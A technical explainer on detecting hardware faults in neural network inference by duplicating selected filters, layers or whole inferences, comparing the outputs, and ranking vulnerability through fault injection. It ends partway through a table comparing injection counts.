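# Selective Duplication and Output Comparison for Detecting Hardware Faults in Neural Network Inference

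## How can a hardware fault change a network's answer, and how does duplication expose it?

Neural network inference uses a trained network to produce an answer, such as the label "car" for a photograph. The work is almost entirely multiplication and addition, and it runs on a graphics processor (GPU) or on an accelerator, a chip built mainly for this arithmetic. Occasionally a hardware fault puts a wrong number in the middle of the calculation. A fault is a physical defect or disturbance, such as a multiplier that no longer works properly or a particle strike that flips a bit. Often the wrong number doesn't affect the answer, but sometimes it changes the label. Engineers call this silent data corruption because the program neither crashes nor raises an alarm, so nobody notices the error.

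Doing the calculation twice and comparing the results can expose hardware faults, but it roughly doubles the computation. Selective duplication aims to keep most of the benefit by repeating only the parts of the network where an error is likely to reach the answer. Whether that can work depends on how a wrong number affects the calculations that follow it.

### One image, one network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a common type of network for images. A small one might sort road photographs into cars, trucks and bicycles. Each layer computes a new block of numbers from the previous layer's output, and the first layer starts from the pixels. Convolutional layers typically account for 90% to 97% of the computation, according to *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience* by Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues.

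A convolutional layer holds a set of filters. Each filter is a small grid of numbers, say three by three, called weights, which are fixed by training. The hardware lays the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the nine products. One multiplication plus one addition to the running sum is a multiply-accumulate operation, or MAC, the usual unit for measuring how much computation a network does. After some further processing, the total becomes one activation (some authors say "neuron"). The filter then moves along a step and the hardware repeats the calculation. Once the filter has covered the whole input, its activations form a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern appeared in the image. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps. In deeper layers, a filter usually spans all the feature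 maps of the previous layer, so a single activation can take hundreds or thousands of MACs.

The tidying turns out to matter a good deal. In the accelerator that Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline*, weights and activations are 8-bit whole numbers between −128 and 127, while the running sum sits in a 32-bit register to leave room for growth. If *a* stands for the input activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant that the layer adds, the hardware in effect computes

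y = clip(round((b + Σ a·w) / 2^S)).

Dividing by 2^S means shifting the sum S bits to the right, and clipping sets any value outside the 8-bit range to the nearest limit. Next comes a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Some layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block. Finally, the softmax function converts the final scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

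### What a flipped bit does

Suppose one activation should be 20, or 00010100 in binary. If a particle strike flips the second bit from the left, the value becomes 84.

If that activation shares its pooling block with 97, 31 and 12, pooling keeps the 97 with or without the error, so every later number in the network is unchanged. This is called masking, which means that an error's effect disappears before it reaches the network's final answer. ReLU can also mask errors, since it turns both −3 and −60 into zero. If the flip had hit the running sum instead, the shift might have discarded the error. With S = 6, for example, sums of 1,300 and 1,308 both become 20. Clipping reduces an error that adds a million to the sum to an output of 127, which limits the damage but doesn't necessarily remove it.

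If the same flip occurs in a block where 20 was the largest value, pooling passes on 84. The next layer multiplies 84 by its weights, and every filter that covers that position produces a wrong total, so one wrong activation becomes many. Whether the label changes depends on how far the final scores move and how close they were to begin with. Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of a picture that a fault-free network labels a car, with car at 83% and truck at 11%. In one faulty run the two scores swap, and the network answers "truck". In another, car drops to 58% and truck rises to 36%, which leaves the label unchanged. The first run is the dangerous one because its output looks normal. "Truck" is a valid class, and its score is the same 83% that the correct answer had.

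To find out how often each outcome occurs, Jonckers and colleagues used fault injection, the deliberate corruption of a value during execution. They ran each test image once without faults as a reference, then repeatedly with one bit flipped in a random register at a random moment. When LeNet, a small CNN, classified handwritten digits, flips in the most sensitive register changed the class about 2.5% of the time. When a slightly modified LeNet classified small colour photographs, the highest rate was 30%. The researchers attributed the increase to the second network's lower accuracy, 70.8% against 98.6% for the first. They reasoned that its top classes tended to score closer together, so a smaller error could swap them. That is plausible, but the images also differed, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of accuracy.

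### Passing and lasting faults, in arithmetic and in memory

A chip computes with logic gates, which combine bits, and flip-flops, which hold a bit from one clock tick to the next. A particle can hit a flip-flop and reverse its bit directly. It can also deposit charge in a gate and cause a brief voltage glitch, which does harm only if a flip-flop captures it. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) warn in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* that lower voltages and faster clocks have made these glitches too common to neglect, though much earlier work ignored them. Either way, the result is a soft error, a temporary wrong value that leaves the device undamaged. Duplication relies on the fact that repeating the calculation a moment later gives the right number.

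Other faults persist, such as a cell or wire stuck at zero or one. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes this as a common failure in memristive hardware, where electrical resistance represents the weights. A calculation that runs twice on the same broken circuit may produce the same wrong result both times, in which case comparing the results does not reveal the fault.

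The effect of a fault also depends on where the wrong value sits. *AFarePart* (2025), a work on accelerators for small devices, separates faults in activations from faults in weights. A flipped activation affects at most the inference in progress, but a flipped weight in memory can affect every inference until it is reloaded. Both copies of a duplicated calculation may also read that same wrong weight.

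Engineers have a mature, low-overhead defence against hardware faults, at least in memory. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores a few check bits beside each word of data. When the word is read, the hardware recomputes the check bits, and a mismatch shows that a bit has flipped. If only one bit has flipped, the pattern of the mismatch also shows which one to repair. This works because the data read from memory should equal the data written to it.

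ECC can't catch a multiplier's mistake, because the hardware derives the check bits from the multiplier's output. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) gives the example of a soft error that makes 2 + 2 come out as 5. ECC memory will store the 5 with check bits that are correct for 5, and will return it intact whenever the program reads it. Kosaian and Rashmi note that hardware protection for processing units typically requires duplicate circuits, which cost more than ECC. The risk that remains when memory is protected is not negligible. Tyagi and colleagues assumed protected memory throughout their study of the Ethos-U55, a commercial accelerator for embedded devices, and all four versions of the chip still fell short of the strictest automotive requirement.

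### Computing everything twice, or three times

Duplication with comparison runs a computation twice and treats any difference between the results as a sign of a fault. The two runs can happen one after the other on the same circuit or at the same time on separate circuits. Digital arithmetic gives the same bits whenever the inputs and the order of operations are the same, so a mismatch means that a fault occurred. A soft error can go undetected only if both runs go wrong in the same way or the comparison itself fails.

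A mismatch does not show which copy is right, so the system has to run the computation again or fall back on a safe action. Triple modular redundancy avoids this delay by performing the computation three times and taking the majority result, which corrects a single error. Many applications do not need immediate correction. Kosaian and Rashmi concentrate on detection because knowing that a catastrophic error has occurred often matters more than continuing quickly afterwards.

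Both methods add substantial overhead when applied to a whole network. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) estimates that full duplication can double the running time or the power and halve the number of inferences a system completes per second. Duplicating hardware also takes up chip area. In dual-core lockstep, two processor cores execute the same program in step while a circuit compares their outputs, and Tyagi and colleagues put the area overhead at 100%. Triplication adds 200% to the computation, not counting the vote.

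Some manufacturers duplicate the hardware anyway. The driving computer that Tesla introduced in 2019 has two identical chips on one board, and according to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, each has its own power supply, memory and operating system. Both chips receive the sensor data. Each computes its own plan for what the car should do next, and a safety processor compares the two plans before the car acts on them. The board draws 72 watts, 36 for each chip. VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self-driving chip is six times more powerful* quotes Tesla's Pete Bannon as saying that the machines exchange their plans and "make sure they're the same". Because the comparison happens after planning, an error that changes a few activations but not the plan should raise no alarm.

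Tesla's current computer, AI4, keeps the two-chip layout. TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus* describes both sides as running the same tasks and checking each other's results in real time. Some cars may already have a different design. Buyers of 2026 Model Ys found a computer labeled "AP45", which Electrek's *Tesla quietly starts shipping Model Y with new AI4.5 computer* (2026) suggested, without confirmation, might hold three chips. In December 2026, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Tesla had dropped its planned next chip, also called AI4.5. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*, adds that Tesla's cars will stay on AI4.

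According to a write-up on Cadence's community site, Tesla's engineers said at the 2019 presentation of the original computer that they had designed its two chips to run either redundantly or separately. The hardware makes full duplication possible, but it is harder to establish how much of today's driving software uses it.

Much of the demand for detecting these faults comes from safety standards. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, grades functions by the risk that their failure would pose, up to a top level called ASIL-D. Tyagi and colleagues give the requirement at that level, which covers airbags and antilock brakes, as fewer than ten failures per billion hours of operation for the whole chipset. Such a low rate matters across a fleet, because a million cars, each on the road for an hour a day, accumulate a billion hours in under three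 years. Kosaian and Rashmi point to fault-injection and neutron-beam experiments in which soft errors caused mispredictions at rates above what automotive standards allow. A manufacturer can have the car respond to such an error by repeating the inference or stopping safely, but only if the error is detected.

### Why protect only part of it

Full duplication repeats every MAC, whether or not an error there could change the answer. Most errors do not change it. Even in the worst case that Jonckers and colleagues found, which was the most sensitive register of the least accurate network, about seven in ten bit flips did not change the predicted class.

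The harm also depends on which register the flip hits. In the simplest network tested, which reads digits with three fully connected layers, flips in the 32-bit register that accumulates the sums changed the predicted class up to about 25% of the time, while flips in the 8-bit registers had little effect. A 32-bit register can hold a far bigger error, and the accumulator also keeps its contents for longer, so an error has more time to do damage. By contrast, flips in the pooling register of the smallest version of the accelerator changed LeNet's output scores almost 18% of the time on the digit task, but almost never changed the predicted digit.

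Tyagi and colleagues found a similar imbalance between whole blocks of the Ethos-U55. The units that direct data flow and decode weights tended to cause more silent corruption than the others. By duplicating only those two and using sturdier flip-flops in two more, the researchers could meet the ASIL-D requirement with 38% extra area instead of 100%. But some blocks that were relatively fragile with one network were less so with another, so a scheme that suits a handful of networks may not protect a different one well enough.

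Some parts of a network are also more vulnerable to faults than others, whatever chip it runs on. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* cites earlier evidence that disturbed weights do more harm in a convolutional network's lower layers, which are nearer the input, than in its higher ones. *HarDNN* used mostly error injection to estimate each feature map's vulnerability, the probability that a fault arises there and corrupts the final answer. Averaged over the CNNs studied, 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the output corruptions. Duplicating only those maps would still miss about a quarter of the corruptions, and the computation saved depends on how many MACs the chosen maps take, since a map in one layer can take many times as many as a map in another.

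## How is part of a network duplicated and compared?

Engineers who duplicate only part of a network must choose the size of the unit to copy, from one machine instruction to a whole inference. This choice determines how precisely they can target the protection, how often the system compares results and how much work it repeats after a mismatch.

### Instructions, kernels and activations

At the smallest scale, duplication copies individual instructions, so it works for any program, not only a neural network. Huang and Li (2026) describe this scheme for ordinary processors in *Detecting Soft Errors in Parallel Software with LLM-tuned Instruction Duplication*. As the compiler translates source code into machine instructions, it inserts a copy of each one. The copies use their own registers, so they form a separate calculation beside the original. At the end of each basic block, a short run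 of instructions that always execute in sequence, an added instruction compares the two results. If the results differ, the program reports an error and can return to a saved checkpoint; otherwise, it continues to the next block. The scheme doesn't duplicate instructions that write to shared memory, because the program has already checked the values being written, and Huang and Li assume that error-correcting codes (ECC) protect them afterwards.

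Instruction duplication catches errors early and works on almost any program, but it adds a lot of overhead. *SwapCodes* (Sullivan, Hari and colleagues, 2018) notes that on a GPU it roughly doubles the registers in use and doubles the arithmetic in each thread, one of the many parallel strands of a GPU program. The checking instructions add further work. *Optimizing Software-Directed Instruction Replication for GPU Error Detection* reports an average slowdown of 69% before optimisation. Instruction duplication is also hard to limit to part of a network. In a typical convolution, the same multiply instruction runs in a loop for every filter, so duplicating it protects all of the filters, not just selected ones.

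A kernel is a program that a GPU runs across many threads at once, and a layer usually takes one or a few kernels. Engineers can launch a kernel twice and compare the two outputs without changing its code, which helps if it belongs to a vendor's closed library. But the second output takes up extra memory, and this method can't protect only part of what the kernel computes.

Duplicating individual activations allows much finer selection than duplicating whole feature maps, but there are far more of them. Mahmoud and colleagues count about 11 million activations in ResNet50, a widely used image network, compared with 26,560 feature maps. The important activations also change from image to image. A bicycle on the left of one photograph and on the right of the next produces high values at different positions in the same feature map, so choosing which activations to protect in advance would often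 mean protecting the wrong ones.

Some designs choose what to recompute while the network is running. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier accelerator, Aphelios, that sorts its outputs in hardware and recomputes only the most significant activations on a smaller array of multipliers. Together with duplicated control logic, this adds 30.6% to the chip's area and 33% to its energy use. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) selects individual MACs. It runs LeNet-5 on a reconfigurable chip, and a processor beside it rechecks the MACs with the largest magnitudes in the final layers. Rechecking about 5% of the network's MACs caught every misclassification in the fault-injection tests. However, LeNet-5 is tiny by current standards, and the paper warns against applying its selection threshold to other networks or accelerators.

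### Copying a filter

Feature maps are a practical unit to duplicate because a network has few enough of them to analyse each one, and each is small enough that engineers can protect only part of a layer. To duplicate a feature map, engineers copy the filter that produces it. Suppose a layer has 64 filters of equal size, and engineers want to protect the eight most vulnerable feature maps. Before deployment, they add a copy of each of the eight filters, so the layer produces 72 feature maps when it runs. The system compares each of the eight maps with its duplicate, then drops the duplicates because each filter in the next layer has weights for exactly 64 input maps.

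Duplication raises the layer's MACs by 8/64, or 12.5%. If the layer accounts for a tenth of the network's computation, the total rises by 1.25%. Comparing the outputs adds little computation. With feature maps of 56 by 56 activations and 576 MACs per activation, computing the eight copies takes about 14.5 million MACs, and checking them takes 25,088 comparisons.

Duplicating filters doesn't change the trained weights, so the network's fault-free output stays the same. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that earlier methods based on feature maps required retraining, which is costly and may be impossible if the model or its data are proprietary. Each filter is also applied across the whole image, so its importance depends less on where an object appears.

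An error in any of the 56 unprotected maps raises no alarm. Some alarms will also be unnecessary. The copy involves as much arithmetic as the original, so roughly half of the mismatches should come from faults in the copy, which the system discards anyway.

### Repeating a layer, and checking it later

Layers are easier to handle, since a network has only dozens of them and software already runs them one at a time. Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, in *Selective Hardening of CNNs based on Layer Vulnerability Estimation*, run a chosen layer, run it again on the same input and then run a small checking layer that compares the outputs. If they match, the network continues. If they differ, the software repeats that layer. The added time for layer *i* is

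added time = tᵢ + cᵢ,

where tᵢ is the time the layer takes and cᵢ the time the check takes.

Their measurements on a small GPU board show how much the second term matters. In a network that predicts steering angles from camera images, the three convolutional layers took 76 to 85 milliseconds each, and their checks took less than 0.4 milliseconds. For one layer that only adds a constant to each value, the check took 0.389 milliseconds, longer than the 0.158 milliseconds for the layer itself. That is still trivial beside the network's total of 243 milliseconds, but checks would take up a larger share of the running time in a network made of many small, fast layers.

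Layer duplication also repeats every feature map in a layer, even if a few of them account for most of the layer's vulnerability.

The largest unit that can be duplicated is the whole inference. Software runs the network twice and compares only the final results, so it needs just one check and no access to the model's internals. Mahmoud and colleagues repeat only uncertain inferences and suggest that the repeat could use a smaller, faster version of the model. Unlike a check after each layer, a final check does not flag errors that the network has masked. However, the system detects an error only at the end and then has to repeat the whole inference.

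In the delayed comparison that Mahmoud and colleagues propose, the next layer starts immediately on the original feature maps while the system compares them with their duplicates. This removes the check from the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the total running time. However, the system must keep the copies in memory for longer. Later layers may also have used the wrong values by the time the system finds a mismatch, in which case it must discard their results too. It must also withhold the final answer until the last check has finished. Delayed comparison saves little time for layers like the steering network's convolutions, where an immediate check adds about half a percent to the layer's time. It is more useful where checks are slow relative to the layers.

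### When exact equality is a fair test

The simplest comparison checks whether the two copies' outputs match in every bit. This is safe for networks that compute in 8-bit whole numbers. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the register can hold it, so fault-free copies agree exactly. Mahmoud and colleagues, who tested filter duplication on 8-bit networks, say that it produces no false alarms by design. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that on ARM processors, 8-bit results also don't depend on which version of a routine the software picks for the processor.

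Floating-point numbers are harder to compare because they keep a limited number of significant digits, and the hardware rounds after every addition. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 to it twice therefore leaves it unchanged, but adding 1 + 1 first and then adding the result gives 16,777,218. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines the partial sums. If two runs combine them in different orders, the last few bits may differ, and an equality test will then report a fault that didn't happen.

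Whether the order of additions changes depends on how the copy runs. Repeat runs on a single device typically match, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but two GPU architectures may use different routines for the same matrix multiplication. The matrix units in successive generations of NVIDIA chips also round differently. Runs on one device can still differ if a kernel uses atomic additions, in which threads add their partial sums to a shared total as they finish. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that the order then depends on the GPU's scheduler and can change from run to run. Without atomic additions, the software and the shapes of the inputs fix the order.

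When eight copied filters sit in the same layer as the originals, they normally go through the same routine. If a programmer ran the copies as a separate small layer, the library might pick a different routine for the smaller shape, and the sums could disagree even without a fault. A repeated inference should also use the same batch (the group of inputs that the GPU handles together), because *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that image generators can give results that depend on the batch when they run on GPUs.

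Engineers can often make an exact equality check valid again by fixing the order of the additions. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) examines deterministic replacements for atomic additions, including the options in PyTorch, a common neural network framework. Where the order cannot be fixed, the comparison has to treat results that differ by less than a set tolerance as the same, so any error smaller than the tolerance will go undetected.

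### A cheaper copy in lower precision

If the two copies don't have to agree exactly, one of them can use lower-precision arithmetic. Fernandes dos Santos, Brandalero and colleagues (2021) tried this on NVIDIA's Volta GPUs in *Reduced Precision DWC*, running the original calculation in 64-bit floating point and the copy in 32-bit. Volta has separate units for the two formats, so the copy can use hardware that a 64-bit program would leave idle.

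The program rounds the inputs to 32 bits for the copy, performs both calculations, then rounds the 64-bit result to 32 bits and measures the difference. To set the tolerance, the researchers ran each program without faults on sample inputs and recorded how much the results differed. In a trial of single additions and multiplications on random numbers between 0 and 1, a relative tolerance of about one part in ten million was just wide enough to eliminate false alarms, and it caught about 75% of injected errors. Narrowing the tolerance quickly caused false alarms, while widening it reduced detection only slowly. No setting could catch every error, because the 64-bit format has 29 more fraction bits than the 32-bit format and an error confined to those bits is too small to detect.

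A later summary, Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech, in *Understanding and Improving GPUs’ Reliability Combining Beam Experiments with Fault Simulation*, credits the method with coverage of up to 86%, with 13% more time and 24% more energy. That sounds like one result, but in the original paper the three figures belong to different tests:

- The 86% is the best detection rate for small test programs under a neutron beam, where the average was 74%.
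- The 13% is the extra time for a large matrix multiplication. Energy use rose by 62% in that test, and the method detected 63.4% of injected errors.
- The 24% is the extra energy for a program that only performs additions and compares the copies once every 1,000 operations. It took just 0.1% more time, and the method detected 59.8% of injected errors.

The fault-injection results also include ordinary duplication, with both copies in 64-bit arithmetic and one check at the end:

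| Program | Copy | Extra time | Extra energy | Injected errors detected |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Additions, check every operation | 32-bit | 34.9% | 104% | 67.1% |
| Additions, check every 1,000 operations | 32-bit | 0.1% | 24% | 59.8% |
| Additions | 64-bit | 94.2% | 111% | over 95% |
| Matrix multiplication | 32-bit | 13.0% | 62% | 63.4% |
| Matrix multiplication | 64-bit | 70.3% | 108% | over 95% |

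The copy that uses fewer resources saves a lot of time and a smaller amount of energy, but misses far more errors. Detection was better under the neutron beam than with injected faults, probably because neutrons often corrupt several bits at once, while each injected fault flipped only one. Under the beam, duplication in general led to more total errors than in unprotected programs because the extra work gave the neutrons more to hit, but far fewer errors went undetected.

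In the matrix multiplication, about 90% of the missed errors changed the result by less than 1%. To test whether such small errors matter, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues altered values inside YOLOv3, an object-detection network, by 1%. None of the 1,000 injections caused a misdetection, whereas about 12% did when the errors were between 1% and 100%. They calculate that counting the small errors as tolerable raises the effective detection rate to between 95% and 98%. This is a reasonable measure for programs that can tolerate small inaccuracies. However, the overheads and detection rates were measured on 64-bit programs, and many deployed networks already run in 8 bits, which leaves much less precision to give up.

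### The same unit later, or another unit now

Running the copy later on the same unit needs no extra circuits, but it can miss lasting faults and doubles the time the duplicated part takes.

Running both copies at once avoids the delay of running them in turn only if the second unit would otherwise be idle. In Safe-NEureka, an accelerator for satellites with 16 processing elements in a four-by-four grid, both halves of the grid would otherwise be in use. They work on different outputs for jobs that tolerate occasional errors, such as sorting through images of the Earth. For critical jobs, such as avoiding a collision in orbit, both halves compute the same outputs, and a circuit compares them bit by bit. One half then runs a clock cycle behind the other, so a disturbance that hits both at once affects them at different steps and is less likely to cause identical errors.

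Tedeschi and colleagues simulated the circuit and injected 100,000 faults in each test. Without protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result. With duplication, 0.20% to 0.25% did. The extra circuits added only 15% to the accelerator's area, but layers took 70% to 90% longer and used 88% to 123% more energy than on the original design. The copies ran side by side, but each had only half the multipliers, so the time saved was modest. The comparison itself took little time, 24 of roughly 19,500 clock cycles in one example layer.

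A processor can switch Safe-NEureka between its two modes from one job to the next, so software could in principle duplicate only the vulnerable layers and run the others at nearly full speed. However, the published tests used one mode for a whole network.

The copy can also run on a different kind of processor, as in *Emulated Integrity Replica*. The main accelerator may still have to pause during the check. If it does, rechecking everything would stop it for about 0.53 milliseconds, so the design rechecks only the top 30% of MACs, which cuts the pause to 0.17 milliseconds. Summation order also becomes a problem again, because different processors may add the same values in different orders. A floating-point copy on another chip may therefore need a tolerance even at full precision.

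### What happens after a mismatch

When the outputs differ, the system usually repeats the calculation, and how far back it must go depends on the scale of the check. It repeats one layer with layer duplication, but the whole inference if the check is at the end of the network. With reduced-precision duplication, a mismatch may come from rounding rather than a fault, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues recommend rerunning both copies from the previous check in 64-bit arithmetic.

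When outputs don't match, Safe-NEureka repeats only the affected tile, a small block of outputs. For a simple convolution with 64 input feature maps, this takes 150 clock cycles, or 0.3 microseconds. A single error lengthened such a job by 5.86% with 8-by-8 maps and by 0.48% with 28-by-28 maps. Tedeschi and colleagues compared this method with software that restarts the whole job. On a larger layer, restarting halved performance at 2,000 faults per second, while repeating tiles halved it only at a million faults per second.

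Those fault rates are far from realistic. Even at the rate the researchers cite for extreme solar events in high orbit, a memory of a million bits would suffer about one upset every nine seconds. A better reason to repeat small pieces is that the delay is predictable. The accelerator needs a fixed number of cycles to redo a tile, so engineers can allow for the delay when planning for a deadline, whereas a restart can waste almost all the work done if the fault comes late in the job.

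Retrying works only if the fault goes away. Safe-NEureka repeats a tile for as long as the outputs disagree, so a permanent defect in one half could keep it repeating the same tile indefinitely. A practical system needs a retry limit and a fallback for when that limit is reached.

After a mismatch, the system can replace the suspect values with zeros and continue, an option Mahmoud and colleagues mention. This relies on the network tolerating the missing values, which is risky with selective duplication because engineers duplicate the feature maps where errors tend to change the answer. A system that receives a steady stream of camera images can instead discard the whole answer and wait for the next frame. Triple modular redundancy would avoid this interruption. If mismatches continue, or if a missing answer would be dangerous, the system has to stop safely. In a vehicle, for example, a separate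 controller that doesn't depend on the faulty chip could bring it to a halt.

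## How is the vulnerability of each part measured?

Engineers usually measure vulnerability by fault injection, counting how often errors in one part of the network change the answer. For a layer, the result is the layer vulnerability factor, a measure proposed by Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech (2018), in *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs*:

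layer vulnerability factor = injections in the layer that change the answer / all injections in the layer.

If 5,000 fault injections in a layer change the network's answer 150 times, the layer's vulnerability factor is 3%. In YOLO, an object-detection network, the factor fell in the layers leading up to a max pooling layer and rose again afterwards, because pooling discards three of every four values, along with many of the errors. Injections at the input of the two fully connected layers near the end caused no silent corruption.

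### How likely a fault is to start there

The layer vulnerability factor takes for granted that a fault has occurred in the layer. A fragile layer that does little work may cause fewer wrong answers than a sturdier one that does most of it. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore multiply two probabilities for each feature map:

vulnerability = P(an error originates in the map) × P(that error changes the answer).

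Each feature map's vulnerability is the product of two quantities, called origination and propagation. The sum of these products is the vulnerability of the network, and each map's share of that total determines its rank.

Suppose map A accounts for 2% of the network's MACs, and an error in it changes the answer 0.5% of the time. Map B accounts for 0.1% of the MACs, and an error in it changes the answer 4% of the time. Multiplying the two figures for each map gives 0.0001 for A and 0.00004 for B. Map A therefore contributes 2.5 times as much to the network's vulnerability, even though an error in B is eight times as likely to change the answer.

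Fault injection supplies only the propagation term. For the origination term, Mahmoud and colleagues use the map's share of the network's MACs. They assume that ECC protects the memory, so most errors start in the arithmetic, and that a map with twice as many multiplications has twice as many opportunities for a fault. This is reasonable if every MAC occupies the same unprotected circuits for the same time, but it is harder to defend on a GPU.

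The 2018 study of YOLO used a layer's running time as a proxy for its chance of suffering a fault. Most layers took about the same time, even though their instruction counts varied greatly, because a small layer leaves much of the GPU idle. Estimates based on running time therefore give a small layer about as many faults as a large one, while estimates based on MACs give it almost none. The true number is probably between the two, because idle multipliers can't corrupt anything, but the scheduler and the registers that hold the layer's data are exposed for as long as the layer runs.

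Some errors start outside the multiplications and additions. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers used by GPU instructions while language models were running. Of 200 silent corruptions, 11% came from wrong memory addresses. In one case, the GPU computed the right number but stored it in the wrong place. Instructions that calculate addresses were much more vulnerable than the common floating-point ones, so an instruction's type predicted its vulnerability better than how often it ran. The proportions may differ for a CNN, but a MAC count leaves out address errors on any network.

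Mahmoud and colleagues say that engineers can calculate origination from hardware details such as circuit failure rates, but *HarDNN* leaves that refinement to future work. The weakness matters mainly when comparing maps from different layers. Filters in the same layer are normally the same size and run in the same kernel, so their ranking depends almost entirely on propagation.

### Injecting faults and counting the changes

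To test one feature map, Mahmoud and colleagues choose a random image that the network classifies correctly, a random activation in the map and a random bit of its 8-bit value. They flip the bit, let the network finish and check whether the class has changed. They repeat this 12,288 times and estimate propagation as the fraction of runs in which the class changed. The seven CNNs they studied have almost 70,000 feature maps in total, so testing them all took 855 million bit flips.

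They needed so many because changed answers are rare. If the true rate is *p* and the number of injections is *n*, a 99% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by about

2.58 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If the true rate is 1%, 12,288 injections give a margin of about 0.23 percentage points, so the estimate should fall between roughly 0.77% and 1.23%. With 640 injections, the margin is about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate, because only about six injections would change the answer. With 64 injections, there is a 53% chance of seeing no changed answers, which would make the map look perfectly safe.

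Mahmoud and colleagues give 0.23 percentage points as an upper limit on the error, but that limit holds only for maps with a true rate of about 1% or less. At 5%, the margin is about half a point, which is still smaller relative to the rate, so the most fragile maps are the easiest to identify. Maps with rates of 1.0% and 1.2% are hard to rank even after 12,288 injections, but confusing them does little harm because their rates are so similar.

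The margin of error for a whole network can also be much smaller than the margins for its parts. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used 5,000 injections of each type per program and reported a worst-case margin of error of 1.96 percentage points at 95% confidence. If they spread those injections evenly over YOLO's 32 layers, each layer received about 156, and the worst-case margin for each layer would be nearly 8 points.

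In *HarDNN*, about 2,000 injections per map took 35.5 hours for ResNet50 on one GPU. At that speed, 12,288 per map would take about nine days.

Choosing the injections more carefully can save time. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the same bit flip can have opposite effects on different floating-point numbers. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number turns 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷, but turns 3 into practically zero. The method sorts the values in each layer into intervals where a given flip causes a similar change. It assigns more injections to common intervals with hard-to-predict outcomes, then weights each interval's result by how often its values occur.

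ResNet8 is small enough for an exhaustive test of 9.4 million activation faults, which provided a check on the estimates. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an earlier statistical method, and its average errors stayed within the 1-point target. The largest reduction in injections, by a factor of 72.1, was on a larger image network that was impractical to test exhaustively. But a 1-point target is too loose for ranking feature maps whose rates are around 1%. It suits larger differences, such as those between layers or between the high and low bits of a number. The tests also covered only 32-bit floating point, whereas the CNNs that Mahmoud and colleagues tested used 8-bit values.

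A sample can be a tiny share of all possible faults and still be accurate, because the margin of error depends mostly on the number of injections. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) sampled about 1.21% of the possible faults in one CNN and 0.55% in another, and exhaustive tests confirmed the results. How the sample is drawn matters more than its size. *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023) found that a random campaign and a badly designed statistical one both missed critical aspects of U-Net, a network that labels regions of an image. A properly designed sample of 0.07% of the faults measured each layer's vulnerability to within 1 point at 99% confidence.

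### Measuring the loss instead of counting changed classes

Counting only how often the predicted class changes discards information from most runs. If 1% of injections change the class, the other 99% all count as zero, whether the error vanished in the next layer or nearly changed the class.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a metric called ΔLoss that also uses those runs. It is based on cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of error in training. For a single image, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the earlier car example, the loss was 0.186 without a fault (83% for "car"), 2.207 in the faulty run that answered "truck" (11% for "car") and 0.545 in the faulty run that still answered "car" (58%). Counting changes in the predicted class gives these two faulty runs scores of 1 and 0, while the changes in loss are about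 2.02 and 0.36.

For *N* injections into a feature map, the metric is the average size of the change:

ΔLoss = (1/N) × Σ |L₀ − Lᵢ|,

where L₀ is the loss without a fault and Lᵢ is the loss in the *i*th faulty run. This average takes the place of the propagation probability when ranking the maps. It isn't a probability, though, so it can show that one map is more vulnerable than another but not how often either will cause a wrong answer.

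The substitution could distort the measurement in two ways. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, an error that makes the network more confident in the right answer counts as damage. The logarithm also gives extreme runs a lot of weight. An error that cuts the probability of "car" from 83% to one in a million adds 13.6 to the sum, almost seven times as much as the "truck" error, although each produces one wrong label.

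Neither problem seems to have made the ranking inaccurate. Mahmoud and colleagues injected 10 million faults into each network while it processed 10,000 images that they hadn't used in the analysis. The maps ranked highest by ΔLoss accounted for close to the predicted share of class changes.

They also measured how much the metric reduces the number of injections needed. Their reference was the ranking from 12,288 injections per map, with changed classes as the measure. For each ranking, they added up the vulnerability of the maps from the top down to get a rising curve, then took the average gap between that curve and the reference curve. The table shows how many injections per map each metric needed to come within 1% of the reference.

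| Network | Counting changed classes | ΔLoss | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 2,560 | 896 | 2.9× |
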